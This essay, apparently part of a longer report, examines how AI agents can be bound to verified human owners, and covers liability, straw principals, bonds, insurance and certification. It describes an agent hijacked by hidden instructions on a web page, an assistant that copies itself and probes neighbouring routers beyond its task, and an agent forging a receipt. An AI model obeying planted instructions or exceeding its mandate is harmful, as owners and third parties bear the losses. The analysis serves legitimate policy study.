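The builders planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026. No launch announcement or enrollment figures for agents or owners seem to have appeared by late November, though the system may have opened quietly. The paper reports no measurements. The builders have promised to publish the numbers of bound agents, cases of misuse and traces when they can, probably as ranges, since some of the data belongs to the government. They add that zero traces could mean either that the system deters abuse or that hardly anyone uses it.

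Several other Chinese projects do have figures, and their similar names make them easy to confuse with this one. The most prominent is GB/Z 185-2026, a set of seven guidance documents on how agents should connect to each other. *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), from China's industry ministry (MIIT), explains that registration providers verify each agent, open an account for it, and give it a unique code, which they can later suspend or revoke. *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that officials issued more than 2,000 of these codes at a conference in July. Those codes identify agents in key industries, and the figure doesn't measure how many people have bound agents through the State Information Center.

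The guidance is voluntary, but according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, China's standards body plans to make the rules on identity codes mandatory after pilot tests. Every agent operating in the country might then need a code. A mandatory code wouldn't by itself force owners to bind their agents to a verified identity, but agents could no longer lawfully operate unregistered, as they can now.

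The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, runs an agent-identity network separate from the State Information Center's system. The network registers agents, checks their identities and helps them find one another. 厦门日报's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) reports that a trial began in Xiamen on September 18, after an earlier one in Beijing. Six applications joined at the start of the Xiamen trial. The State Information Center's system was due to launch in the same quarter.

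National rules that eleven government departments published in November may give the center's system firmer legal support. They take effect on March 1, 2027, and cover digital identities that people manage themselves. IT之家's *国家网信办等十一部门联合公布《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》，2027 年 3 月 1 日起施行* (2026) describes an arrangement much like the one in the builders' paper. Registration is voluntary, the public-security authorities verify individuals through the national identity service, and companies may not use the verification data for profiling or marketing. Users can also sign their own credentials authorizing someone to handle business for them. The rules encourage using these identities for AI agents but don't require it.

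China's plan for 2026 to 2030 also calls for standards on agent identifiers. Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* points out that the plan doesn't yet prescribe how to authenticate agents or establish their authority to act for a user. China therefore has at least three ways to give an agent an identity, but hasn't announced which ones services will have to recognize.

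### Who should hold the link

Someone has to hold the link between Alice and her agent, and that holder can reveal her identity or refuse to. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* compares three possible holders: Alice herself, the state, and a group of parties who must cooperate to reveal it.

#### The user

The European Union is letting the user keep the link. Its digital identity wallet is an app that stores official credentials, such as a national ID, and lets the holder choose what to show. Alice could prove that she is an adult without giving her name. EU law requires every member state to offer a wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is for people and organizations and doesn't include a way to bind an agent, so Alice would still need something like a delegation token to connect her agent's key to her wallet.

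The builders of the Chinese system object that Alice can choose to reveal nothing, which makes accountability voluntary. This objection is weak because their own system is voluntary too, and under either system a ticket seller can refuse agents that don't provide what it asks for. Their objection about what happens after a fraud is stronger. If the resale site asked only for proof that Alice was an adult, no one can make the wallet produce her name once she has disappeared with Carol's tickets. If the site asked for her name at the start, it also holds the names of all its honest customers. A user also can't sensibly decide what to disclose each time when her agent makes thousands of calls a day, although she could presumably set a rule in advance.

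The wallet also has a technical weakness. EU law bars issuers from tracking, without permission, how people use their credentials. But in the current formats, the issuer's signature on a credential stays the same each time the holder shows it. If a ticket seller passed that signature back to the government that issued it, the government could recognize it and learn where Alice had been. This criticism comes from the builders of a rival system, but others can check it because the format is published.

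#### Several parties who must cooperate

In a threshold scheme, *n* parties each hold a share of a secret key, and at least *k* of them must work together to use it. Alice's agent could attach her encrypted name to each transaction, and nobody could read it unless *k* of the parties agreed.

Suppose three parties share a secret, the number 7, and any two of them can recover it. The designer picks a random slope, such as 4, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 4*x*, which crosses the vertical axis at the secret. The first party gets the point where *x* = 1, which is (1, 11), the second gets (2, 15) and the third gets (3, 19). One point doesn't reveal the secret, because a line through it can cross the axis anywhere, but any two points determine the line. From (1, 11) and (3, 19), the slope is (19 − 11) / 2 = 4, and going back one step from 11 gives 7. If recovery requires *k* parties, with *k* greater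 than two, the designer uses a curve of degree *k* − 1. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, and the parties can decrypt a message without assembling the key in one place.

The builders credit Köpsell, Wendolsky and Federrath with a 2006 design for anonymous communication that used threshold cryptography to reveal a user's identity to the police but to no one else involved. The builders concede that such a scheme resists abuse better than their own. They didn't use one because the ministry's identity service already returned anonymous reference numbers, and a threshold scheme would have required rebuilding that service.

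The Chinese system also needs two parties, but anyone who obtained copies of both its tables could unmask every owner in an afternoon. The parties in a threshold scheme could keep their shares in hardware that handles one case at a time, which would make mass tracing slow and conspicuous. They also don't all have to be government agencies. A court, a privacy regulator and a consumer group could each hold a share.

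The builders doubt this would happen, because they expect a state to appoint all the parties, whose independence would then depend on institutions again. Running the scheme for a whole country would also be expensive, because the parties would have to replace lost shares and be available whenever a legitimate case arose. With three parties and a threshold of two, Carol's case could proceed with one party offline but not with two.

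#### Choosing between them

The builders suggest that the state hold the link if the owner has more reason to fear companies, because the state can keep names from every business. If the owner has more reason to fear the state, users should hold the link themselves. If the courts can't restrain the state, nobody should build the state-held version, however badly companies behave.

This rule is reasonable for a country but awkward for individuals, because a dissident and a shopkeeper in the same city may fear different things, and a national system applies the same rule to both. A threshold scheme that includes some independent parties would suit more people, if a government could be persuaded to set one up.

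The choice also affects trade. The builders predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, splitting the market for agents between the two groups. There are no agreements yet on recognizing agents' identities across borders. If Alice bound her agent in China and sent it to a European ticket site, the site could check the signature on the agent's proof but could not make a Chinese agency identify her.

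## From a name to accountability: liability, hijacked agents and straw principals

Suppose the police trace the forged receipt and tell Carol that the agent belongs to Alice. Carol is still short $150. Alice is *traceable*, meaning someone can link the agent's action to her name. To recover the money, Carol also needs Alice to be *liable*, meaning the law makes her pay for the harm, and *answerable in fact*, meaning Carol can reach her and she can pay.

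A credential mainly helps with tracing. Even if it traces an agent to Alice, a court could decide that she isn't liable because a thief had stolen the agent's key, or she could be clearly liable but bankrupt.

### Whether a victim needs a name

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* argues that a victim can get a legal remedy only if the harmful action can be reliably traced to a definite legal person. It argues that monitoring an agent, relying on its reputation and blocking harmful actions in advance don't provide that remedy. Carol could have a complete recording of the fraud and still have nobody to sue. A bad rating might warn the next seller, but it wouldn't repay her. Preventive controls will always miss some frauds, and the victims of those frauds will need a remedy.

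The argument is right about lawsuits against the owner, but victims often get their money back without suing the owner. A deposit held by the resale site could repay Carol no matter who Alice was. Banks reverse card payments for customers who never learn who cheated them. Maritime law lets some creditors sue the ship itself and have it sold when the owner doesn't appear.

So Carol needs a way to recover money from someone a court can order to pay, such as a website, a bank or an insurer. She needs Alice's name if the loss is larger than the money set aside, or if she wants Alice prosecuted. For a $150 fraud, a deposit is probably the better remedy, because suing Alice could easily cost more than the tickets.

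### Alice's liability under current law

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so Alice's AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense. This makes purchases fairly simple. US federal law has recognized contracts made by software since 2000, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. If Alice's agent orders two seats within the limits she approved, she owes the money.

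Harm to other people is more complicated. If Alice told the agent to forge the receipt, she committed fraud herself. If she only told it to get cheap tickets and it came up with the forgery on its own, her liability depends on which of two main standards applies, as Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) explains. Under negligence, Alice pays if she failed to take reasonable care and the harm was foreseeable. Under strict liability, she pays however careful she was, but courts usually reserve this for abnormally dangerous activities. Carol would therefore probably have to prove negligence, and most of the evidence would be on Alice's server.

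Courts might also borrow from the rules for human agents, which *How to Count AIs* cites. A principal is liable for a wrong that she authorized or later approved, and for carelessness in choosing or supervising the agent. An employer is also liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but not for conduct unrelated to their job. When the employer isn't liable, the victim can still sue the employee. Carol can't sue Alice's software, so if Alice isn't liable, Carol may have nobody to sue.

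Desai and Riedl (2026) object to imposing rules for humans on software. They start with the potential problems and ask how computer science can solve them. They argue that client-server architecture, in which a service's own computers decide what a visiting program may do, handles several of these problems, with controls arguably stronger than those the law places on human agents. For example, the ticket seller prevents the loss by automatically refusing orders above Alice's limit. The resale site could have protected Carol in the same way by confirming the payment itself before she transferred the tickets.

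Interface proposes shifting liability gradually from users to developers as agents become more autonomous. It draws on UK law on self-driving cars, which holds the manufacturer or software developer responsible for how a car drives itself. The reasoning is that control has passed from the user to the developer. That reasoning doesn't fit Alice's case well, because she chose the model, configured the software and could have shut the agent down at any time, while the model's developer could do none of this.

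The few decisions and statutes so far don't let defendants avoid liability by blaming the AI system itself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they weren't careless or that somebody else caused the harm.

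### Thin identity and the A-corp

*How to Count AIs* calls the link between an AI's actions and a human principal *thin identity*. In its example, a user lets an assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small open-weight models to examine nearby routers. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small models no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the agent that authorized the change. A court has to know who sent that agent before it can consider whether anyone was negligent.

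The paper argues that thin identity isn't enough, because owners can't predict or supervise everything their agents do. It also proposes *thick identity*, which means sorting AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can reward and punish the AIs directly. The AIs would only have to act as though they were pursuing goals, whether or not they are conscious.

To provide both kinds of identity, the paper proposes the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. For Alice, it might work like this:

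1. She registers an A-corp and discloses that she owns it. Any later change of ownership takes effect only when it is publicly recorded.
2. She puts $1,000 into the company and gives her agent its master key.
3. The agent issues limited keys to any helpers it uses, such as one that can look at seat maps but can't spend money.
4. The ticket seller checks the agent's signature and spending limit against a public registry.
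5. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the signatures from the helper's key to the master key, the company and Alice.

Anything an AI does under the company's credential legally counts as the company's act. The company can't argue that the AI exceeded its role, as an employer sometimes can about an employee. Carol would therefore not have to make a difficult argument about supervision.

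But the A-corp would have limited liability, so Alice would normally lose only what she had put into it. If its agent did $100,000 of damage, the victims might have only $1,000 to divide. Courts can sometimes make a company's owners pay, for instance if the owners mixed its money with their own or used it to hide a fraud. But they may not do so just because the company has too little money. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), the defendant owned shares in ten taxi companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court ruled that thin insurance and few assets did not by themselves make him personally liable. Alice would still be liable for wrongs she ordered herself and for negligently creating a harmful system.

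An A-corp would therefore make Alice easier to trace and her company's liability easier to prove, but it could leave her victims with less money than if she had run the agent in her own name. *How to Count AIs* defends limited liability partly because it gives owners an incentive to register, and partly because punishing them for harms they couldn't have prevented deters nobody. It argues that courts should have little tolerance for owners who abuse the company form, and it leaves open the option of unlimited liability if the gentler version fails.

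The paper also predicts that the AIs themselves will be careful, because a company that keeps paying damages will run out of money for computing power. That might influence an agent that manages a warehouse for years, but an agent that exists for ten minutes to buy two tickets has much less to lose.

### Registration with a bond

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes three levels of registration. The basic level gives an agent a unique identifier, which makes it visible to the legal system. The standard level records more about the agent and offers legal protections as an incentive to join. The full level requires a surety bond, a guarantee that money will be available if the agent causes harm. The bond would be held in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money when certain conditions are met. The full level also requires a contract, written for both people and software,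 that sets out how to resolve disputes.

Only the full level guarantees that there is money for Carol to collect. Werbach hopes the registry's information will make agents insurable and that insurance will encourage registration, without a government mandate.

*How to Count AIs* expects voluntary registration to fall short. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle can't ask for its registration beforehand, a money launderer doesn't want to see an agent's registration, and many ordinary businesses would prefer not to check. The paper would eventually require agents to register and businesses to verify them, and it suggests making businesses that don't check jointly liable for the resulting harm. Mandatory registration is more convincing than a voluntary system, since a tout's business partners have no reason to insist on knowing who he is. The paper also sees little use for blockchains, which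 are designed for anonymity and independence from governments, in a registry meant to tie agents to known people.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that the law has to create registration and identification systems for agents as well as rules about their conduct.

### Argentina's bill for companies run by AI

Argentina may take a different route. Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* reports that the government sent Congress a bill to overhaul its companies law on May 29, 2026. The bill would allow AI agents to run companies, which would not need human shareholders. President Javier Milei called limited liability a precondition for such companies when AI systems exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*.

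The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that legal personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. In reply, Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) pointed out that Harari's book *Sapiens* praises the limited liability company as one of humanity's most ingenious inventions.

The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that the bill still requires a human to answer for the company's debts. Under the bill, the company would also have to include "Automatizada" in its name and pay from its own assets for harm its agents cause, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, by the three scholars who proposed the A-corp. The bigger gap is in tracing, because the bill doesn't provide for a registry, digital keys or disclosure of the company's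 real owners. Carol would have a right to compensation from the company but might not be able to find out which company it was.

No country seems to have passed a general law requiring every AI agent to have a named responsible person. California's law applies only once a victim has found someone to sue.

### A hijacked agent with a valid credential

Suppose Alice's agent visits a fan site to compare seats. A ticket tout has added text to the page, invisible to people, that instructs any agent reading it to buy from his listing. The agent follows the instruction and pays $150 for two seats behind a pillar. It signs the order with its own key and attaches Alice's token. The order is within her limits, so it passes every check.

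*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* argues that nobody can frame a principal for something she didn't authorize, because an attacker can't forge the link between her and an agent. That protects Alice from a stranger who tries to register an agent in her name, but not here, where the link is genuine and the attacker changed only what her agent read.

The token's limits cap the loss at the ticket site but do not restrict what the agent can do elsewhere, such as sending Carol a forged receipt.

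If the ticket seller isn't part of the scheme, should it or Alice bear the loss? An A-corp would have to pay because the agent used its credential. Under negligence law, the result would depend on Alice's precautions. Hidden instructions are a well-known danger, so a court might expect her to keep the agent off unfamiliar sites or approve each purchase herself.

If the agent paid by credit card, Alice might dispute the charge with her bank. US law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorized use to $50, but use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorized. Alice gave the agent permission to buy tickets with the card, so the bank could argue that the purchase was authorized.

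There is a good reason to make Alice pay an innocent seller even if she was careful. The records of what the agent read are on her own server, where she could alter them. If hijacking were a complete excuse, a fraudster could put hidden text on a web page, send an agent there and blame the page. Alice could still try to recover the money from the tout. She probably wouldn't find him, but unlike the seller, she could have set a lower spending limit. A criminal conviction, however, should require proof that she intended the fraud.

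### An agent that several people share

Suppose Alice, Bob and Dana work for a small events company and share one agent. Bob may spend up to $200 and Dana up to $5,000. Bob asks the agent for good seats for Saturday's client, and it uses Dana's authority to spend $1,200.

If the credential names the company and covers the order, the company owes the ticket seller the money, whichever employee made the request. The company then has the harder job of working out what happened. *How to Count AIs* suggests giving each task its own limited token, which investigators can trace to its source. Bob's request would then have had a limit of $200, and the seller would have refused the order.

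Separate tokens don't keep what Dana and Bob tell the agent apart in its memory, though. Dana may have told it last week that this client always wants the front row, and the agent may have remembered this when Bob asked for good seats. The token would show whose authority the agent used but not whose words led to the purchase. The company would need a record of the messages to find that out, and it might find that both of them contributed.

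The company can at least fix this itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which one organization governs every agent from those that several organizations share and those on the open internet. A single organization can change any agent or rule in its own system, but loses that power once its agents deal with other people's.

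If Bob secretly uses the agent to buy tickets for his own resale business, the A-corp would be liable because it answers for everything done under its credential, whereas an employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee's private scheme. The A-corp rule favours ticket sellers, who can't tell Bob's private orders from the company's, and gives the company a reason to watch what he does with the agent.

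Three friends who share an agent have no company to name on its credential. If the credential names only Alice, a victim of Bob's or Dana's orders will pursue her first. She becomes a stand-in for them, perhaps without realizing it.

### Straw principals

A straw principal is a real, correctly verified person who is named on a credential but doesn't direct the agent. The person who does direct it, the instigator, may have paid, threatened or deceived the straw, or stolen the straw's identity. Tracing then works as designed but leads to the wrong person. As *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* acknowledges, a "definite" legal person isn't necessarily the responsible one. China's one-time face check would let a single straw bind any number of agents to their name.

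The American Arbitration Association's *Identity Trust and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* warns that AI agents can create synthetic identities at scale and pass verification checks with generated documents. Issuers can make it harder to get credentials for an invented person by meeting applicants face to face or checking a government database, but neither measure stops a straw principal, who is a real person with a real passport.

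A straw principal's liability depends on how he became involved. If he knowingly rented out his name for a fraud, he may be an accomplice. If his identity was stolen, he should owe nothing, but he may have to spend months proving the theft.

### What verified accounts cost

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* claims that every real-name registration system has produced a market in verified accounts. It cites *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), in which Thomas, McCoy and colleagues followed 27 sellers of fake Twitter accounts for ten months. They bought about 120,000 accounts for roughly 1 to 20 cents each and used them to build a detector that found several million more from the same sellers. Twitter disabled 95 percent of those. The researchers estimated that the sellers had earned between $127,000 and $459,000.

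That is good evidence of a large market in cheap fake accounts, but weak support for the claim about real names. Twitter didn't require real names, and the sellers created the accounts automatically, so the study can't show how readily people sell their own identities.

Thomas and other colleagues tested a stronger check in a later study, *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014). They bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and examined 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse. Many sellers were passing the phone check with free internet phone numbers. Account prices fell by 30 to 40 percent, until Google began to penalize verifications from the phone carriers that sellers abused most. A verification requirement can therefore become cheaper to evade unless the issuer keeps changing it.

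Biometric checks are closer to the agent case because they require a real person. CoinDesk reported in May 2023 that World's verified credentials were on sale in China for as little as $30. World said that some people had completed the iris scan in person but had their credential delivered to someone else's app, which gave that other person control of a credential from a valid scan.

Idena, a blockchain network that tries to give each person one account, had a similar problem. Its members had to solve picture puzzles at the same time, so that nobody could solve them for many accounts. *Compressed to 0*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, describes how organizers got around this by paying real people part of the rewards to solve the puzzles, while the organizers controlled the accounts. A few organizers came to control a large share of the network.

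These prices are probably too low for a straw principal. Selling a Twitter account carries very little risk, but someone who puts his name on a fraudulent agent may be questioned by the police. He would presumably want more than $30, at least if he understood the arrangement.

### Why a penniless straw defeats deterrence

A simple model shows what tracing can and can't achieve. Let *T* be the chance that investigators trace a person, *E* the chance that the victim then enforces a judgment, *H* the harm and *A* the person's assets. The expected penalty is

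*P* = *T* × *E* × min(*H*, *A*).

The last term is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because a court can't collect money that a person doesn't have. The numbers below are illustrative and assume that an agent steals $100,000.

| Person | *T* | *E* | Most a court could collect | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner with $500,000 | 0.9 | 0.5 | $100,000 | $45,000 |
| Straw with $200 | 0.9 | 0.5 | $200 | $90 |
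| The same straw, with perfect tracing and enforcement | 1 | 1 | $200 | $200 |
| Instigator with $500,000, hidden behind the straw | 0.05 | 0.5 | $100,000 | $2,500 |

Better credentials can raise the straw principal's penalty from $90 to at most $200. If the instigator pays him $500, the instigator's total expected cost is $3,000, and the fraud brings in $100,000.

Even the solvent owner has an expected penalty of less than half of what she could steal, so deterring a deliberate thief takes fines or prison as well as compensation. The threat of prison can also deter a penniless straw, if he knows what he is involved in. He may also identify the instigator in return for a lighter sentence. If that raised the instigator's chance of being traced from 5 to 40 percent, his expected penalty would rise from $2,500 to $20,000. An instigator who recruits by anonymous message and pays in digital money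 can avoid much of this risk, because the straw won't know who he is.

The model gives better results for careless owners. Suppose an honest owner's agent has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $100,000 of harm, and a $500 safeguard would cut this to 0.5 percent. The safeguard prevents $1,500 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. An owner with $500,000 in assets faces an expected penalty of $45,000 after an accident. The safeguard saves her 1.5 percent of that, or $675, so she buys it. An owner with only $10,000 faces an expected penalty of $4,500 and saves just $67.50, so she has no financial reason to buy it. Even though she is the agent's real owner, a credential with her name on it gives her much less incentive to be careful than it gives the wealthier owner.

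### Insurance

Compulsory insurance could pay victims when the owner can't. Interface describes the UK rules for self-driving cars, under which the insurer compensates the victim promptly and then recovers the money from whoever could best have prevented the harm. Under a similar scheme for agents, Carol would need only the agent's policy number, and the insurer would have to look for Alice.

The rules would have to cover deliberate fraud, because ordinary liability policies usually exclude a policyholder's intentional wrongdoing. But honest owners would then pay for the straws' fraud through their premiums. If 10 of 1,000 policyholders were straws whose agents each stole $100,000, the insurer would pay out $1 million, or $1,000 per policy, which is more than Alice would pay for coverage to buy two tickets.

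The instigator would also pay $1,000 for the straw's policy, but a premium that small wouldn't deter a $100,000 theft. Insurance deters him only if the insurer can tell which applicants are straws. The insurer has a strong financial reason to try, and could refuse people with no history or charge more for agents that handle other people's money. These measures would also make insurance expensive for honest newcomers.

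Insurers don't seem ready for AI agents. According to GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, insurers' existing policies expose them to agent risks they mostly haven't priced, and they are adding more exclusions. It also finds that agents are becoming harder to insure because their abilities appear to be growing faster than their reliability.

### Caps on agents per person

Capping the number of agents each person can bind would stop one straw from binding a thousand. Suppose each agent can steal $150 before somebody notices, and a straw charges $500. Without a cap, an instigator can pay one straw and steal $150,000 with a thousand agents. With a cap of ten, he needs 100 straws, who charge $50,000 in total, and he still makes $100,000. With a cap of three, each straw's agents steal at most $450, which is less than the straw's fee, so the instigator loses money.

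The result depends heavily on the price of a straw principal. At the $30 reported for World's credentials, even a cap of one agent per person would leave a profit of $120 per straw principal. Caps are therefore most useful against low-value abuse.

Recruiting many people is also risky. If each of 100 straws has an independent 1 percent chance of going to the police, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. But a cap can burden honest users, since a company may need hundreds of agents. If companies are exempt, instigators will register companies. *How to Count AIs* expects registration and funding costs to discourage people from creating many A-corps, but the effect would depend on how high a government set those costs.

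IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a draft proposal, would count devices instead of people. It ties each identity to a security chip whose key nobody can copy, so a thousand identities require a thousand devices. The draft argues that this makes large-scale identity fraud too expensive. But if a chip cost $20 and an instigator stole $150 with each identity, they would still make $130 per identity. The draft also accepts virtual security chips, which software can create in large numbers on one machine, so the issuer would have to limit those another way.

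### Bonds

A bond deals more directly with the straw's lack of money, because it sets money aside before the agent acts. Under a surety bond, a third company, the surety, promises to pay the victim and then recovers the money from the principal. The surety won't want to make that promise for a stranger with no money unless it gets collateral, so the instigator has to risk his own money. Carol can claim from the surety, so she doesn't have to trace anybody.

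The bond has to be large enough to remove the profit from the theft. If Carol has an 80 percent chance of a successful claim, a $10,000 bond costs the instigator $8,000 on average, which won't deter a $100,000 theft. The bond would have to be $125,000. For a $150 fraud it would have to be $187.50, which Alice could probably afford to set aside for a week.

The same bond mustn't guarantee too many transactions at once. If 50 sellers each rely on Alice's $187.50, her agent could cheat all of them, and most would recover almost nothing. Someone has to reserve part of the bond for each open transaction and refuse new transactions once the whole bond is reserved.

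Someone also has to decide who was at fault. A smart contract can release money automatically, but it can't reliably determine whether a receipt is forged or whether Carol is lying to get Alice's deposit. Werbach's dispute-resolution contract addresses this, although an arbitrator could easily cost more than $150. For small purchases, the resale site would probably have to decide itself, as many marketplaces already do.

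With those arrangements, a site could limit each agent's open transactions to 80 percent of its bond and worry much less about whether the named owner is a straw. This works for ticket sales because the site knows roughly how much an agent could take. Setting a bond is much harder for an agent that can send messages to strangers or run code on other people's computers, because the damage could be many times the value of any transaction.

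## Whether a verified principal makes an open-weight agent legitimate

A bond can repay Carol after Alice's agent cheats her, but a ticket seller has to decide whether to deal with a home-made agent in the first place. People who favour binding agents to their owners think the seller can do so without hearing from the model's developer. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before it admits an agent, a service needs somebody who will have to answer for the agent, and a way to cut the agent off.
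2. A verified principal provides both, whoever made the model.
3. An issuer can verify the principal without the developer's approval.
4. So an agent that runs on an open-weight model can be legitimate without developer gatekeeping.

The conclusion doesn't follow as written. The premise is that a service needs somebody to blame and a way to cut the agent off, but the conclusion also requires that these two things be enough to give the service a good reason to admit the agent. Most of the disagreement is about whether they are enough.

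### What Alice's name leaves out

However honest, solvent and easy to find Alice is, her name doesn't tell the ticket seller how her agent will behave.

Finding Alice is enough to remedy some harms. If her agent orders the wrong seats, the seller can cancel the order and charge her for the trouble. Chan and colleagues call mechanisms for undoing an agent's actions "rollbacks", and ticket sellers already have one, since they can issue refunds. But a hospital can't take back a leaked medical record, and knowing whose agent leaked it won't help the patient much.

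A service doesn't always need to know how an agent behaves in general, because it can sometimes check the agent's work. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a client may not know how reliable a software-engineering agent is, but can run software to verify the code it delivers. Similarly, the ticket seller can confirm that an order is for two seats and that the payment has cleared. This works if everything the agent does passes through a check that the service controls. A hospital can review a diagnosis that an agent submits, but it can't see what else the agent does with the records it has read.

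### Certifying behaviour

When a service can't check the work, it could ask for a certificate from someone who has examined the agent. Chan and colleagues list some claims a certificate might contain: which tools the agent can use, how capable it is after any modifications, how much it may do without human approval, and how it handles sensitive information. A certificate for Alice's agent might state that it asks her before spending more than $100 and deletes card details after each purchase.

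An independent tester could check both claims without the model's developer. The seller would also need evidence that the agent placing the order is the one the tester examined. That requires hardware attestation, which Alice's home server may not support.

Chan and colleagues recommend that certificates include only what testers can feasibly know, and they doubt that anyone can usefully bound the chance that an agent will *ever* break a safety rule. Claims about future behaviour can also go out of date as an agent continues to operate. Certifying developers and hosting companies instead would be cheaper, because one audit would cover many agents. But Chan and colleagues point out that this could fail if many people modify and run their own agents, and those agents need another way to be accepted as legitimate.

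### The TRUSTe privacy seal

A certifier may not check a claim even when it can be checked. The best-documented example is TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether TRUSTe's seal helped people find trustworthy sites.

In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman judged which sites were trustworthy using data from SiteAdvisor, a company with automated systems that visited websites. One system gave each site a new email address and counted the messages that followed. Another installed any programs the site offered and scanned for spyware. In a sample of more than 500,000 leading sites, 5.4 percent of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the rest.

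A seal is good news only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

*P*(seal | trustworthy) > *P*(seal | untrustworthy).

If sealed sites were a small part of the sample, Edelman's percentages imply that untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to have the seal. Seeing the seal should therefore have made a careful shopper slightly more suspicious.

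Economists call this adverse selection. Dishonest sites had a lot to gain from looking honest, and TRUSTe didn't do much to keep them out. The companies it certified also paid it, so it would have lost customers by being strict. Edelman cites a report of only two revoked certificates in ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts, and an email address given to it received 485 messages a week.

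TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Another reason for caution is that SiteAdvisor looked for things like junk mail and spyware, while TRUSTe's rules allowed a site to send its users hundreds of emails a week. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But later events supported his account of lax checking. The FTC (2015) approved a final settlement of its complaint that TRUSTe had skipped promised annual rechecks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013.

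Certification isn't hopeless, though. Edelman found that BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did have some positive value.

A company that certified agents would face the same pressure as TRUSTe. A tout would pay for a certificate that got his agents past the ticket seller, while Alice might not bother for two tickets. Supporters of verified principals tend to overlook that identity issuers have the same problem. If one issuer inspects passports carelessly, people who want to hide behind a straw principal will go there, and its credentials will become a reason to distrust the agents that carry them.

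### Licensed drivers and approved cars

Most countries require both a licensed driver and a car that meets technical standards, because even an excellent driver can't do much about brakes that fail. By that comparison, a service needs assurance about the agent itself as well as a verified principal.

However, the approval doesn't have to come from the company that made the parts. In Britain, someone who builds a car from a kit can have an examiner at a test centre inspect that individual car. Alice could in principle have her agent examined in the same way, without the model developer's help. Testing an agent well would be harder, because it can pass a test and then fail on a slightly different web page, whereas brakes that work one day will almost certainly work the next.

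Most places let people ride a bicycle without a licence or an inspection, because bicycles rarely do much damage to others. An agent that can spend at most $150 at one shop is probably closer to a bicycle than to a lorry in the harm it can do.

### When the name matters and when the behaviour does

Some simple arithmetic makes the bicycle comparison more precise. Suppose a service gains *g* when a job goes well, loses *L* when it goes badly, and can then recover *R* from the principal or a deposit. If *p* is the chance of a bad outcome, admitting the agent pays when (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *p*(*L* − *R*). Rearranged, this means that

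*p* < *g* / (*g* + *L* − *R*).

The seller earned $12 in fees on Alice's order of two seats costing $136. Assume that a bad order costs the seller the full $136. For comparison, assume that an agent with access to customer records earns the company that hires it $1,000, but would cost the company $1 million if the agent leaked the records.

| Job | Recovered afterwards | Highest acceptable chance of a bad outcome |
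|---|---|---|
| Ticket order | $0 | 8.1% |
| Ticket order | $100 | 25% |
| Access to customer records | $0 | 0.0999% (1 in 1,001) |
| Access to customer records | $10,000 | 0.1009% (1 in 991) |

If the ticket seller can recover $100, it can accept an agent that goes wrong three times as often. Being able to recover $10,000 barely helps the company with the records, which has to care about how the agent behaves because hardly anyone could pay for the damage.

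Identifying the owner has some value beyond the money, because an owner who expects to answer for her agent may supervise it better. The calculation also leaves out harm to other people. A company that counted only its own losses would take too many risks with its customers' records.

By the same figures, if "Alice" is a straw principal with no money, the ticket seller recovers nothing but can still accept a failure rate of up to 8.1 percent. The company with the records loses very little when the straw can't pay, because it would not have recovered much anyway. But it does lose the supervision it was counting on, because a straw has no control over the agent.

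Swapping the model matters in a different way, because it changes *p*. To be 95 percent confident that an agent fails on less than 8.1 percent of orders, a tester needs 36 representative trials without a failure. Alice could run those herself in an afternoon and repeat them after each upgrade. Showing that the agent fails on fewer than one job in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials, and changing the model puts all those results in doubt. Attackers also make the trials less representative, because they look for failures that testers missed.

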